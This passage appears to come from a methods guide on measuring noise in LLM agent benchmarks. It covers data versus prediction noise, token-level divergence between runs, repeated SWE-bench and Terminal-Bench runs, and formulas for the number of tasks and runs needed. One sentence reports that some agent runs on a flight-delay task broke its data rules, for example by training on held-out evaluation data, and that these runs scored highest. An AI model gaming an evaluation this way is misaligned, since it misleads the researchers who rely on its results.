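In the invented study, each method attempted each of the 34 tasks once. If the researchers repeated it with the same settings, the new method might solve 20 tasks or 24 instead of 22, and some of the 15 discordant pairs would become ties. A single run per task cannot show how large such changes are. Several groups have measured these changes in real agents by repeating runs many times.

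### Two sources of noise

A score depends on which tasks the researchers sampled and on how the method happened to perform on them in that run. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the first source of variation data noise and the second prediction noise.

Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, another answers 52, and neither ever changes an answer. Repeating the test would give the same scores, so there is no prediction noise. But another set of 100 equally good questions could easily reverse the order, because each model's score has a standard deviation of about five across such sets.

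The two sources add up to the total variance of a single result A:

Var(A) = Var_tasks( E_runs[A] ) + E_tasks( Var_runs[A] )

The first term, the data variance, measures how much the tasks differ in their average result. The second term, the prediction variance, is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. If a method solves task i with probability pᵢ, the data variance is the variance of pᵢ across tasks, and the prediction variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A task that the method always or never solves adds nothing to the prediction variance.

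One run per task cannot separate prediction variance (differences between runs on the same task) from data variance (differences between tasks). A method that has a 50% chance of solving each task and a method that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest both score about 50%, with a total variance of 0.25. This is all prediction variance for the first method and all data variance for the second.

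The same formula works for a paired comparison if A is the difference between two methods on a task. Pairing removes the difficulty that both methods share, so the data variance now measures only how much the true gain varies between tasks. Averaging K runs of each method divides the prediction variance by K but does not change the data variance. With N tasks, the standard error of the average gain is therefore

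SE = √( (data variance + prediction variance / K) / N )

Wang estimated these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point.

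Averaging can therefore help a great deal. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang gives the following differences as the smallest that typically reach p < 0.05 at a score of 50%:

| Comparison on HumanEval | One answer per problem | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Which source of noise is larger depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise when the models answered with a lot of randomness and smaller when they answered with little, while the total stayed about the same. Wang attributes the small data noise to current LLMs being similar, since they learn from similar data and tend to find the same questions hard. Two very different agents may not find the same questions hard.

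Wang's rule of thumb for quickly checking a published result with one run per task is that the standard error of a paired difference is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is one method's score and N is the number of tasks. At a score of 50% on five tasks, the standard error is about 22 points.

Researchers need at least two runs per task to measure prediction variance and data variance separately. They estimate prediction variance by averaging the variance within each task. To estimate data variance, they take the variance of the task averages and subtract the prediction variance divided by K, the number of runs per task, because averages of a few runs still vary by chance. When Wang skipped this subtraction on MATH500 with five answers per question, the estimates of data variance were off by about 70%, regardless of the number of questions.

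Estimating run-to-run variance from the total scores of K full benchmark runs is much less accurate than estimating it from the variation within each question across runs. In Wang's simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the within-question estimate.

### How runs drift apart

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most probable token, so two runs from the same prompt should be identical.

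In practice, repeated runs with the same settings rarely produce identical output. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The two runs then continue from different text, which can lead to different commands, command output and solutions.

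*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared pairs of runs by coding agents and located the first token that differed. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference but did not prevent it. For an agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position was token 5 at the model's usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For one built on Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 and token 32.

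In one task, the agent had to change Django, a web framework, so that programmers could loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator` object. Its output in two runs at temperature 0 was identical for the first 93 tokens. In the first run, the agent then planned to search for the `Paginator` class and looked in one specific file. In the second, it planned to check Django's source code and searched a whole directory. The agent broke the file in the first run by inserting its new code in the wrong place, but it solved the task in the second.

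This single example does not show how often a small change in wording decides the outcome. Two runs can differ from the fifth token onwards and still both solve the task. Early divergence explains how scores can vary, but measuring how much they vary requires scoring repeated runs.

Identical runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the model's text. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, infrastructure errors caused up to 6% of tasks to fail. Anthropic also found that the way a cluster enforces memory and processor limits can change what the benchmark measures. If a model runs on another company's servers, that company can change the software behind it between runs.

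### Repeated runs of a large benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores differ between identical runs. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools, and tested each combination at the model's usual temperature and at 0. They ran each of these 12 settings ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table gives the average score, with the run-to-run standard deviation of the whole-benchmark score in brackets.

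| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

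The best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the worst, depending on the setting. A paper that reports one run of a new agent and one of a baseline could therefore show a gain of two or three points even if the new agent is no better.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six combinations. The standard deviation was higher in four of them, though ten runs are too few to establish that any one of these increases is real. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other, so researchers who choose it to reduce noise may be testing a worse method.

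Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about nine full runs to detect a gain of two points with 80% power, and 36 to detect a gain of one point. About two runs are enough to detect a gain of five points. These estimates apply when the standard deviation is known. If researchers have to estimate it, four runs per agent are enough to detect a gain of about 3.6 points, and seven are enough to detect about 2.4.

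Four to seven runs of a 500-task benchmark are therefore quite informative, but only about those 500 tasks, because the calculation includes prediction noise (variation between runs on the same tasks) but not data noise (variation from the choice of tasks).

Prediction noise is much larger with only four to seven tasks and one run each. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 13 points on seven similar tasks and 17 points on four. The 1.5-point figure also implies that two runs of the same agent would disagree on about 22% of tasks. If the tasks in the invented study were equally variable, comparing a method with itself would produce about eight discordant pairs out of 34. The study has 15, so luck alone could account for about half of them.

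### Many runs of one task

A score that can take many values shows more detail than a pass-or-fail result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked agents to improve the code that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. They scored the result on a million flights that the agents never saw.

The measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen late flight a higher risk than a randomly chosen punctual one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The starting code scored 0.7148.

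Three agents were each paired with two models, and each of the six pairings was run 52 times. The pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, while the median run-to-run standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107. Choosing a different agent or model therefore affected the score less than chance variation between runs. Scoring on a million flights determines the AUC to within about 0.0005, so scoring error does not explain that variation.

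Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then worked out what a smaller study would have found. For two agents on the same model, they compared the averages of every possible set of three runs from each agent. The weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases, depending on the pair. Adding runs lowers these rates slowly. Under a normal approximation using their means and standard deviations, the weaker agent would still win 23% to 42% of comparisons with five runs each, and 19% to 41% with seven.

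A second experiment moved the same three agents to a larger model, GLM-5.3, and compared the results with those on its smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. This made it possible to put several kinds of effect on one scale:

| Question | Difference in AUC | In run-to-run standard deviations | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agents improve on the starting code? | 0.0277 | 2.7 | – |
| Is the larger model better? | 0.0091 | 0.9 | 21 |
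| Do two agents differ on GLM-5.3? | 0.0067 | 0.6 | 39 |
| Do two agents differ on GLM-5.3 Flash? | 0.0039 | 0.4 | 113 |

For each model, the table compares the two agents with the widest gap, so other pairs of agents would need more runs. With about 150 runs of each model, the larger model's advantage was 7.1 standard errors from zero, but if each model were run only once, the smaller one would do better 28% of the time.

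On this task, four to seven runs are enough to show that an agent improves on the starting code, but far too few to show which agent improves it more. In the first experiment, with the six pairings, every run that followed the task's rules beat the starting code. The starting code also has a fixed score, which makes this comparison easier than one between two agents whose scores both vary. With a true gain of 2.7 standard deviations, four runs would typically give a p-value of about 0.01 in a t-test against the fixed score.

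Five runs are too few to measure the standard deviation well. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 52 runs, it narrows to between 0.84 and 1.24 times the estimate.

Rare runs can distort a small sample too. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. At that rate, a comparison of two methods with five runs each would include at least one such run about 28% of the time. Researchers who don't inspect the code might mistake that run for an excellent result.

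All of these figures come from one task, and they depend on the year of the data. The programs' gain over the starting code was real on the original year's flights, but when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the average gain fell by about two-thirds, from 0.0280 to 0.0092. On the later flights, 33 of the 446 rule-abiding programs did worse than the starting code.

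### When the number of tasks is the limit

On the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, each agent attempts all 89 tasks at least five times. A reanalysis of these results used a bootstrap that resampled whole tasks, which accounts for both data noise and prediction noise. It found no significant difference between the agents in 24 of the 25 pairs with neighbouring ranks. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%.

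The leaderboard is still informative about larger gaps. Among all 325 pairs, about 77% differed significantly after a correction for multiple tests. Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points across four scaffolds.

Most of the uncertainty came from the number of tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task agreed fairly well, with a within-task correlation between 0.5 and 0.8. At those correlations, five attempts at each of five tasks provide only about as much information as six to eight independent results. Treating all 52,104 attempts on the leaderboard as independent would make confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be.

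The correlation describes one agent's scores, which vary between tasks mainly because some tasks are harder. A paired comparison removes much of that variation, so the correlation does not contradict Wang's finding that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise.

Published margins of error do not always include data noise. Wang points out that the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper cover only prediction noise. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists the top two entries at 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0, a gap far smaller than either margin.

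### When identical runs mostly agree

Prediction noise is small if a method almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves the others. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) found this pattern with a coding agent built on a small model, Gemma 4 E4B. The unchanged agent attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in the first session and 97 in the second, a difference of 1.2 percentage points.

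Over eight attempts at each task, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. Because only those 35 varied, the run-to-run standard deviation of a session's score was 1.01 points. The binomial formula gives 1.75 points because it treats all 512 attempts as independent with the same chance of success. Prediction noise was only about a third of the variance that the formula implies.

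"Never solved" may somewhat overstate how consistent the runs are, because an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Nguyen also measured only one agent, on tasks that were mostly too hard for it.

This pattern can create false confidence in a five-task benchmark. A random draw of five of Nguyen's 128 tasks would have a 20% chance of including none of the 35 with mixed results. Repeated runs would then agree perfectly, and the researcher might conclude that five tasks were enough. The draw would also have an 11% chance of including only tasks that the agent never solved, in which case every run would score 0%, although the agent solves about a fifth of its attempts overall.

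Nguyen's attempt to improve the agent shows why the two sources of noise need to be assessed separately. One modified version succeeded in 118 of 512 attempts on the same tasks, against 97 for the unchanged agent in the same session. That gain of 4.1 percentage points is 2.9 times the standard deviation expected in a difference from run-to-run noise, so it would probably reappear if both versions ran again on those tasks. But a one-sided test that treated each software repository as a cluster gave p = 0.04, which missed the threshold of 0.025 that Nguyen had set in advance. The evidence that the gain would extend to other repositories was weaker, and Nguyen did not call the modified version an improvement.

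Even when noise is low, researchers who try several versions can also mistake chance for improvement. In Nguyen's smaller screening test, with two attempts at each of 48 tasks, the difference between two versions had a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.9 points. If five new versions were all exactly as good as the original, the highest-scoring one would still beat it by 2.4 points on average.

Prediction noise can also be concentrated in a few tasks. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rank laboratory experiments by their measured outcomes, using a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random rankings. They ran one agent, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, five times on each of 29 tasks, and 137 of the 145 runs produced a usable score.

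The pooled standard deviation within tasks was 0.150, but the median task had a standard deviation of 0.089. Four of the 29 tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between runs. A random sample of five tasks would exclude all four about 45% of the time, and the run-to-run standard deviation would then appear to be roughly 0.09. A researcher with four to seven tasks can therefore badly underestimate the noise, even after repeating every run.

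Tu and colleagues also split up the variance of single-run scores across nine agent configurations. Run-to-run noise made up 20%, while 49% came from configurations doing relatively well on some tasks and relatively badly on others. The choice of tasks therefore affects a comparison between two of these configurations more than run-to-run noise does. This is the opposite of what Wang usually found, perhaps because the configurations use models from many different developers. However, Tu and colleagues estimated run-to-run noise from repeated runs of a single configuration, and others may be more or less consistent.

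Very large differences remain visible whichever source of variation dominates. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in two languages and with two styles of prompt. Depending on the model, answers changed between runs on about 10% to 35% of the problems. Ten of the 12 single-run rankings placed at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs. But using three runs instead of one changed none of the significance verdicts, because the differences tested were so large.

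Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues recommend at least two runs, after finding that two runs removed about 83% of the changes in ranking order. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because they compared rankings against one from three runs, and two runs supply most of the data in that ranking.

### What more runs would add to the invented study

The overall gain in the invented study is 26 points, with a standard error of 10.6. With one run per task, the researchers cannot tell how much of that standard error comes from prediction noise, but measurements from real studies suggest a range. The next table shows what the standard error would be if both methods ran more times on the same 34 tasks.

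| Assumed balance of the noise | One run per task | Five runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Wang's comparison of two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified | 10.6 points | 5.0 points | 1.7 points |
| As on MATH500, with data noise at half of prediction noise | 10.6 points | 6.4 points | 4.7 points |
| As among the configurations tested by Tu and colleagues | 10.6 points | 9.3 points | 8.9 points |

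If the new method is a small change to the baseline, the first two rows are more likely to apply, and repeated runs would be worth the money. If it is a completely different agent, the third row may be closer, and five times as many runs would reduce the standard error by only about an eighth.

The researchers could run both methods twice more on the same tasks to see how much of the uncertainty more runs could remove. This would take 136 extra attempts and cost about $60 to $640 at the prices in the first section. It would not show how the new method would perform on a seventh benchmark.

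## Working out how many tasks and runs are needed

Before running a comparison, researchers can work out how large it has to be. They choose the smallest difference that would change a decision, decide whether the claim is about each benchmark or only the average, and estimate how much the results will vary. From these they calculate the number of tasks and runs, and check the answer by simulation.

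### Starting from the decision

The smallest difference worth detecting depends on what someone will do with the result. A company might switch to an agent that costs twice as much only if it solves at least ten percentage points more of its tasks. The gain found in a small earlier study is a poor basis for choosing this difference, because it may be inflated or due to chance.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, planned an experiment this way. Software repair agents often submit a patch after a test passes, even though that test would also have passed on the original buggy code. Xu and Wu wanted to know whether telling the agent about this would make it less likely to submit a patch without any test that detects the bug. They set the smallest effect of interest at 10 points because a change of that size would affect which patches a developer accepts.

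Two pilot studies showed how often agents submitted such patches and how similar repeated runs of the same task were. Xu and Wu used these figures to model the experiment and kept the pilot data out of the final analysis. With 110 tasks and two runs per task in each condition, the experiment had 96% power to detect a 10-point effect. The chance of detecting an effect on both main measures was 91% for 10 points but only 29% for 5 points.

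In the experiment, the feedback reduced the share of poorly tested patches by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9, p = 0.003). The effect is probably real, but Xu and Wu say its practical importance is uncertain because the estimate is below the 10-point threshold they had set. If they had not recorded that threshold, they could easily have presented the result as an unqualified success.

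### The general formula

Suppose both methods attempt the same N tasks, and let s be the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on a task. The average difference then has a standard error of s/√N. To be significant at the 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference δ is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate will fall short half the time. Raising the power to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors:

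δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√N

Solving for N gives

N = 7.85 × s²/δ²

Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many tasks. For 90% power, the 7.85 becomes 10.5.

Miller splits s² into its sources, so that the formula also covers repeated runs. If method A attempts each of n tasks K_A times and method B attempts each K_B times,

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / δ²

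Here ω² is the data variance of the difference, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the prediction variances of the two methods. The first factor is 7.85 for a 5% significance level and 80% power.

In Miller's first example, ω² is 1/9, there is no prediction noise, and the aim is to detect a difference of 3 points. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or about 969 questions. The second example turns the formula around to find the minimum detectable effect:

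δ = 2.8 × √( (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n )

Miller reports that going from one run per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5, given 198 questions, an ω² of 1/9 and a prediction variance of 1/6 for each model.

Miller's formulas are right, but both examples contain a mistake. Miller assumes that each model's expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Each variance is then 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, not 1/9. With the correct value, the first example needs about 727 questions, and the minimum detectable effect in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

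The figures of 969 and 727 also don't apply to agents in general, because the first example assumes no prediction noise. That assumption is realistic when an analyst can read the probability of the right answer directly from the model, but an agent has to attempt the task. With the second example's prediction noise and one run per question, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,600 questions.

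### Tasks scored pass or fail

With one run per task, the difference on a pass/fail task is +1 if only the new method solves it, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise. If d is the share of discordant pairs, the variance of this difference is d − δ², so the formula becomes

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²

In the invented data, 15 of the 34 pairs are discordant, so d is 0.44. The table also shows two lower values. Wang's rule of thumb implies a d of about 0.25 when the methods solve half the tasks, and a small change to an agent might produce an even lower one.

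| Share of discordant pairs | Tasks to detect 20 points | Tasks to detect 10 points | Tasks to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | – | 110 | 463 |
| 0.25 | 41 | 188 | 777 |
| 0.44 (invented data) | 79 | 338 | 1,374 |

At the prices in the first section, running each of two methods once would cost about $70 to $740 on 79 tasks, $300 to $3,200 on 338, and $1,200 to $12,900 on 1,374. Many research groups could afford to look for a 10-point gain if they can find 338 suitable tasks.

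These numbers apply to one test. If researchers want to judge each of the six invented benchmarks alone, they need 79 tasks on each to detect a 20-point gain, or 474 in total. Other claims lead to other numbers:

| Claim about a 20-point gain (invented data) | Tasks per benchmark | Tasks in total |
|---|---|---|
| Better on average over tasks from this mix of benchmarks | about 13 | 79 |
| Better on individual benchmarks, each tested alone | 79 | 474 |
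| The same, with a Bonferroni correction for six tests | 121 | 726 |
| Significantly better on all six benchmarks | 141 | 846 |

The last claim needs the most tasks because all six tests have to succeed. With 80% power on each benchmark, the chance that six independent tests all succeed is 0.8⁶, or 26%. For an 80% chance overall, each test needs 96% power.

A claim about benchmarks in general needs more benchmarks, because each benchmark then counts as one observation. The gains on the six invented benchmarks have a standard deviation of 29 points. If that figure is typical, detecting an average gain of 20 points takes about 19 benchmarks of the same small size. Together they would contain only about 108 tasks, but few fields have 19 suitable benchmarks.

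A pilot gives only a rough value for d. If the invented study were the pilot, the Wilson interval for d would run from 0.29 to 0.61, and the number of tasks needed to detect a 10-point difference could be from about 220 to 470. Cautious researchers plan for a value of d near the upper end of the interval.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, so it can be wrong, and simulation can reveal the error. To simulate the 79-task design, a researcher draws 79 results in which the new method wins with probability 0.32 and loses with probability 0.12, applies the planned test, and repeats this thousands of times. The power is the share of simulated studies with a significant result. For the exact McNemar test, it is about 73% instead of the formula's 80%, and reaching 80% takes roughly 90 tasks. Repeating the simulation with equal probabilities of winning and losing shows the false-positive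 rate.

The formula is least accurate when there are few discordant pairs. If the new method wins 20% of tasks and never loses one, the formula gives 31 tasks. The exact test needs at least six wins to reach significance, and the new method would get that many in only 61% of studies with 31 tasks. Reaching 80% power would take 39 tasks.

The formula works well for larger samples. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, took three pairs of real models whose scores differed by 6 to 10 points and drew 1,000 samples per pair, each of the size the formula prescribed. The difference was significant under the ordinary McNemar test in 80% to 83% of the samples for each pair.

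### More tasks or more runs

If the total number of runs is the only limit, the best plan is to run each task once and use as many tasks as possible. Ten runs on each of Miller's 198 questions make 1,980 runs per model and give a minimum detectable effect of 6.8 points, using the corrected variance. One run on each of 1,980 different questions would lower this to 4.1 points, because adding tasks reduces the data noise as well as the prediction noise, while repeating tasks reduces only the prediction noise.

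Repeated runs become worthwhile when tasks are scarce or expensive. How many tasks they can replace depends on the balance between prediction noise and data noise. The next table applies Miller's formula to the invented data, with a target of 10 points and two balances taken from real studies. Prediction noise dominates on MATH500, while data noise dominates in Tu and colleagues' study.

| Runs per task | Tasks needed, balance as on MATH500 | Tasks needed, balance as in Tu and colleagues |
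|---|---|---|
| 1 | 338 | 338 |
| 2 | 203 | 289 |
| 5 | 122 | 259 |
| 10 | 95 | 250 |
| Unlimited | 68 | 240 |

With the MATH500 balance, a researcher who has only 122 tasks can still detect a 10-point gain by running each one five times. This takes 610 runs per method instead of 338. With the other balance, no number of runs on 122 tasks would be enough.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, turned this limit into a single number, which they call the variance ceiling:

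ceiling = 1 + prediction variance / data variance

The ceiling is the largest factor by which repeated runs can reduce the variance of a score. One study ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts. The median ceiling was 1.34, so even unlimited runs would narrow a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. On average, the models either passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repetition to average out.

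These ceilings are for the scores of single models at a fairly low temperature of 0.3. Pairing removes much of the data variance, so the ceiling for a comparison can be far higher. Calculated from Wang's figures, it is about 5 for MATH500 and about 37 for two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval for the difference by 55% in the first case and 84% in the second. Researchers who plan to compare two methods should therefore calculate the ceiling from paired differences.

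Zhou and colleagues also worked out the best number of runs per task when a new task has a cost of its own, for example because someone has to write and check it:

R* = √( (prediction variance × cost of a task) / (data variance × cost of a run) )

On Tu and colleagues' benchmark, repeating runs is worthwhile once a new task costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per task are best if it costs about 88 times as much. For a paired comparison, a run means one attempt by each method, and the variances should be those of the difference between the methods. If a new task costs $100 and a pair of attempts costs $4, the best number of runs per task is ten with MATH500's balance of between-task and run-to-run variance, and about three with the balance in Tu and colleagues' study.

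Getting the number of runs slightly wrong does little harm. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if problems were ten times as expensive as assumed, staying with five runs would make the interval 1.3% wider than under the best design. If problems were a tenth as expensive as assumed, it would be 9% wider.

A pilot with two or three runs per task is worthwhile even if the main study will use only one, because a single run per task cannot separate the variance between tasks from the variance between runs of the same task. When Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the ceiling on the other half, the average error was 0.18 to 0.27. Using all five runs lowered the error only to 0.16.

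The same logic applies to other ways of dividing a budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. It therefore recommends adding new questions first and, once all 200 available questions are in use, using the rest of the budget to reword the prompts. At large budgets, this roughly halves the error compared with only adding questions.

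*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeating only some of the tasks and using the disagreement between those runs to set the interval's width. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this made intervals a median of 30.6% narrower than uniform random sampling did with the same 1,100 outputs. The gain is largest when repeated runs mostly agree, so it may be smaller for agents whose results vary a lot.

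### Repeated runs of one task

Sometimes the claim concerns a single task, or one fixed benchmark that the researchers run as a whole. The number of runs then depends only on the run-to-run standard deviation, sd. The difference between two averages of n runs each has a variance of 2 × sd²/n. Putting this into the general formula gives

n = 7.85 × 2 × sd²/gap² ≈ 16 × sd²/gap²

runs per method. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use this rule for their flight-delay task, where the standard deviation was about 0.0107. Detecting the widest gap among their six pairings of an agent and a model (0.0095) would take about 20 runs of each. The widest gap between two agents on the same model (0.0053) would take about 66.

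They warn that these counts are probably too low, because they picked the widest gaps after seeing the results. A new study should use the smallest gap that would change a decision.

The rule also underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, because researchers usually have to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs and therefore need a t-test. The threshold for that test is close to 1.96 standard errors with many runs, but 4.30 with two runs per method.

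Bjarnason and colleagues publish a table of required runs based on the normal approximation. For a 5-point gain and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it gives two runs per agent. With two runs each, a t-test would detect that gain only about 45% of the time, so three are needed. For a 10-point gain, the table gives one run per agent, but a single run provides no estimate of the spread. With two runs each, a t-test would detect the 10-point gain about 89% of the time.

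A simple correction is to add one run per method:

n ≈ 16 × sd²/gap² + 1

This correction matters when the required number of runs is below about ten and makes little difference above that. For a 2-point gain with the same standard deviation, it raises the number from nine to ten. The correction is approximate, so simulation is safer if it gives fewer than about four runs.

### Whether a benchmark can resolve an observed gap

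Readers can also apply the formula to a published result. Kotawala's resolution ratio q divides the number of tasks in a comparison by the number needed to detect a gap as large as the observed one with 80% power:

q = N/N*

A gap counts as "resolved" if q, the number of tasks run divided by the number needed to detect the gap, is at least 1. In the invented study, the observed gain is 9/34, or 26 percentage points. Detecting a true gain of that size takes 7.85 × (0.441 − 0.265²)/0.265², or about 42 tasks. So q is 34/42, or about 0.8, and the gain is unresolved even though p = 0.035.

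The two results are consistent because q sets a stricter standard than p = 0.05. If T is the observed gap divided by its standard error, then q = T²/7.85. A gap is resolved when q is at least 1, which requires a T of at least 2.8 (p of about 0.005 or less). A result that just reaches p = 0.05 has a T of 1.96 and a q of 0.49, so a study would need about twice as many tasks to detect a true gap of that size reliably.

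Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair of models, q adds no information to the p-value from the same normal approximation. For the invented data that p-value is 0.011, lower than the exact test's 0.035, which is a reason to be careful with q in small studies. The ratio also assumes that the observed gap is the true one. If the smallest gain of interest is 10 points, the invented study has 34 of the 338 tasks it needs, or about a tenth.

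The ratio is more useful for a whole leaderboard, since it shows which gaps are too small for a benchmark of that size to detect. Kotawala applied it to five models on four benchmarks from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives 40 comparisons. Kotawala also applied it to neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder, 12,032-question version of MMLU.

| Standard applied | Unresolved on Open LLM Leaderboard (of 40) | Unresolved on MMLU-Pro (of 9) |
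|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 11 | 4 |
| Correction for the number of pairs | 14 | 4 |
| Allowing a check after every question | 14 | 5 |
| Clustering by subject | – | 6 |

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, no gap of 2 points or less was resolved under the first standard, while every gap above 5 points was. Even a benchmark with hundreds or thousands of questions can therefore be too small to separate systems with similar scores.

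Clustering by subject greatly increased the number of questions needed to compare the models ranked fourth and fifth on MMLU-Pro. Their scores differed by 6.6 points, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect that gap. But the gap came largely from particular subjects, and accounting for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. This estimate is rough because there are only 14 subjects.

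Kotawala also describes a mistake that halves the calculated sample size. Some calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, so a researcher might multiply their answer by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' results. This works if the calculator's formula includes the variance of both groups, but gives half the right number if it includes only one.

In Kotawala's example, the methods solve 65% and 60% of tasks with a correlation of 0.30, and the correct sample size is 1,028 tasks. The shortcut gives 515 tasks if it starts from the one-group figure of 736, and 1,030 if it starts from the two-group figure of 1,471. Kotawala reports that Cohen's textbook formula, G*Power and the R package pwr all produce 736. The result for pwr is surprising because its standard function for comparing two proportions uses the two-group formula. Researchers can avoid the problem by using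 the discordant-pair formula directly.

On the 40 leaderboard comparisons, pairing itself reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, relative to an unpaired formula. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is for paired comparisons.

### Running only part of a benchmark

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, studied whether running part of a large benchmark would lead to the same conclusion as running all of it. Using public results from agents that had completed whole benchmarks, Huang revealed the tasks in many different orders and checked how soon one could tell from the partial results which of two agents had the higher final score.

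The rule for partial runs could declare a winner or leave the comparison unresolved. It also required tasks from every group in the benchmark, such as every software repository, roughly in proportion to the group's size. Huang called a share of the tasks sufficient if at most 5% of the conclusions were wrong in either direction, at most 5% were reached before the groups were covered, and at most 25% of comparisons stayed unresolved.

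| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Sufficient share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 153 | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 6 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 78 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 276 | Not reached by 95% |

On the two SWE-bench sets, the main obstacle was unresolved comparisons, not wrong conclusions. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, the error rates were low enough, but 94% of comparisons were unresolved. The coverage requirement is part of the reason. When Huang relaxed it by one task per repository on SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks became enough.

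The share of tasks needed can also depend on how large a difference matters. If one agent had to lead by more than 5 points to count as better, 55% of SWE-bench Lite was enough, and for a lead of more than 10 points, 35% was enough. On SWE-bench Verified, the share stayed at 90% for all three thresholds, so a share that is enough on one benchmark may not be enough on another.

Running the cheapest tasks first is risky. On tau-bench, which covers airline, retail and telecom customer service, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost. But this selection never covered the three domains adequately and led to several wrong conclusions.

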